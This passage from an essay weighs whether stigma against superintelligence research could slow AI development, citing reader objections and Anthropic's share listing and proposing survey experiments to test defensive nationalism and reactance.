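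One reader objected that only a nearly universal stigma, as strong as the one on incest or child abuse, would work. He argued that cryptocurrency and gene editing outraged many people but large communities went on developing them, and that pornography is still a huge industry despite some stigma. Miller replied that a small crew can make a pornographic film for a few thousand dollars, while AI needs far more capital, skilled developers and cloud computing. Another reader pointed to cybercrime, which also needs skill and is more stigmatized than pornography, but flourishes where governments tolerate it.

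Miller's reply is strong when applied to private companies. Stigma would only have to reach the few firms that make the most advanced chips, or the investors who pay for data centres. But a government could provide the money and chips itself, and could honour engineers whom others despised. The stigma would therefore need to be nearly universal among governments able to support a superintelligence project, even if many private citizens did not share it.

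AI companies have not so far lost the resources Miller had in mind. More than a thousand AI employees have signed a statement on pacing AI, but the companies have kept building, and Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. This is only weak evidence against him, because his forecast runs to 2043 and the intense stigma he describes has not formed.

### Testing for defiance

The Chinese experiments show that criticism from a rival can shift opinion in the target's favour by roughly three to eight points shortly after people read it. They do not show how long the change lasts or whether a government then spends more on what its critics condemned. In AI, the people who sound most defiant mostly wanted rapid progress before anyone tried to stigmatize superintelligence. The claim that condemnation has won the technology new supporters is still conjecture.

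Researchers could test for defiance by telling one group of Americans that the Chinese government wants superintelligence banned, a second group that European governments do, and a third that American AI engineers do. A control group would read about no such demand. Everyone would then say whether the United States should build superintelligence. The study would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two groups.

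If only the Chinese demand raised support, defensive nationalism would be the likely cause, but if all three did, reactance would be a better explanation. To look for counter-stigma, researchers would have to survey AI engineers and vary whether their colleagues could see their answers. If reading a condemnation made engineers express stronger support for superintelligence in front of colleagues but not in private, they would be treating that support as a badge of honor.
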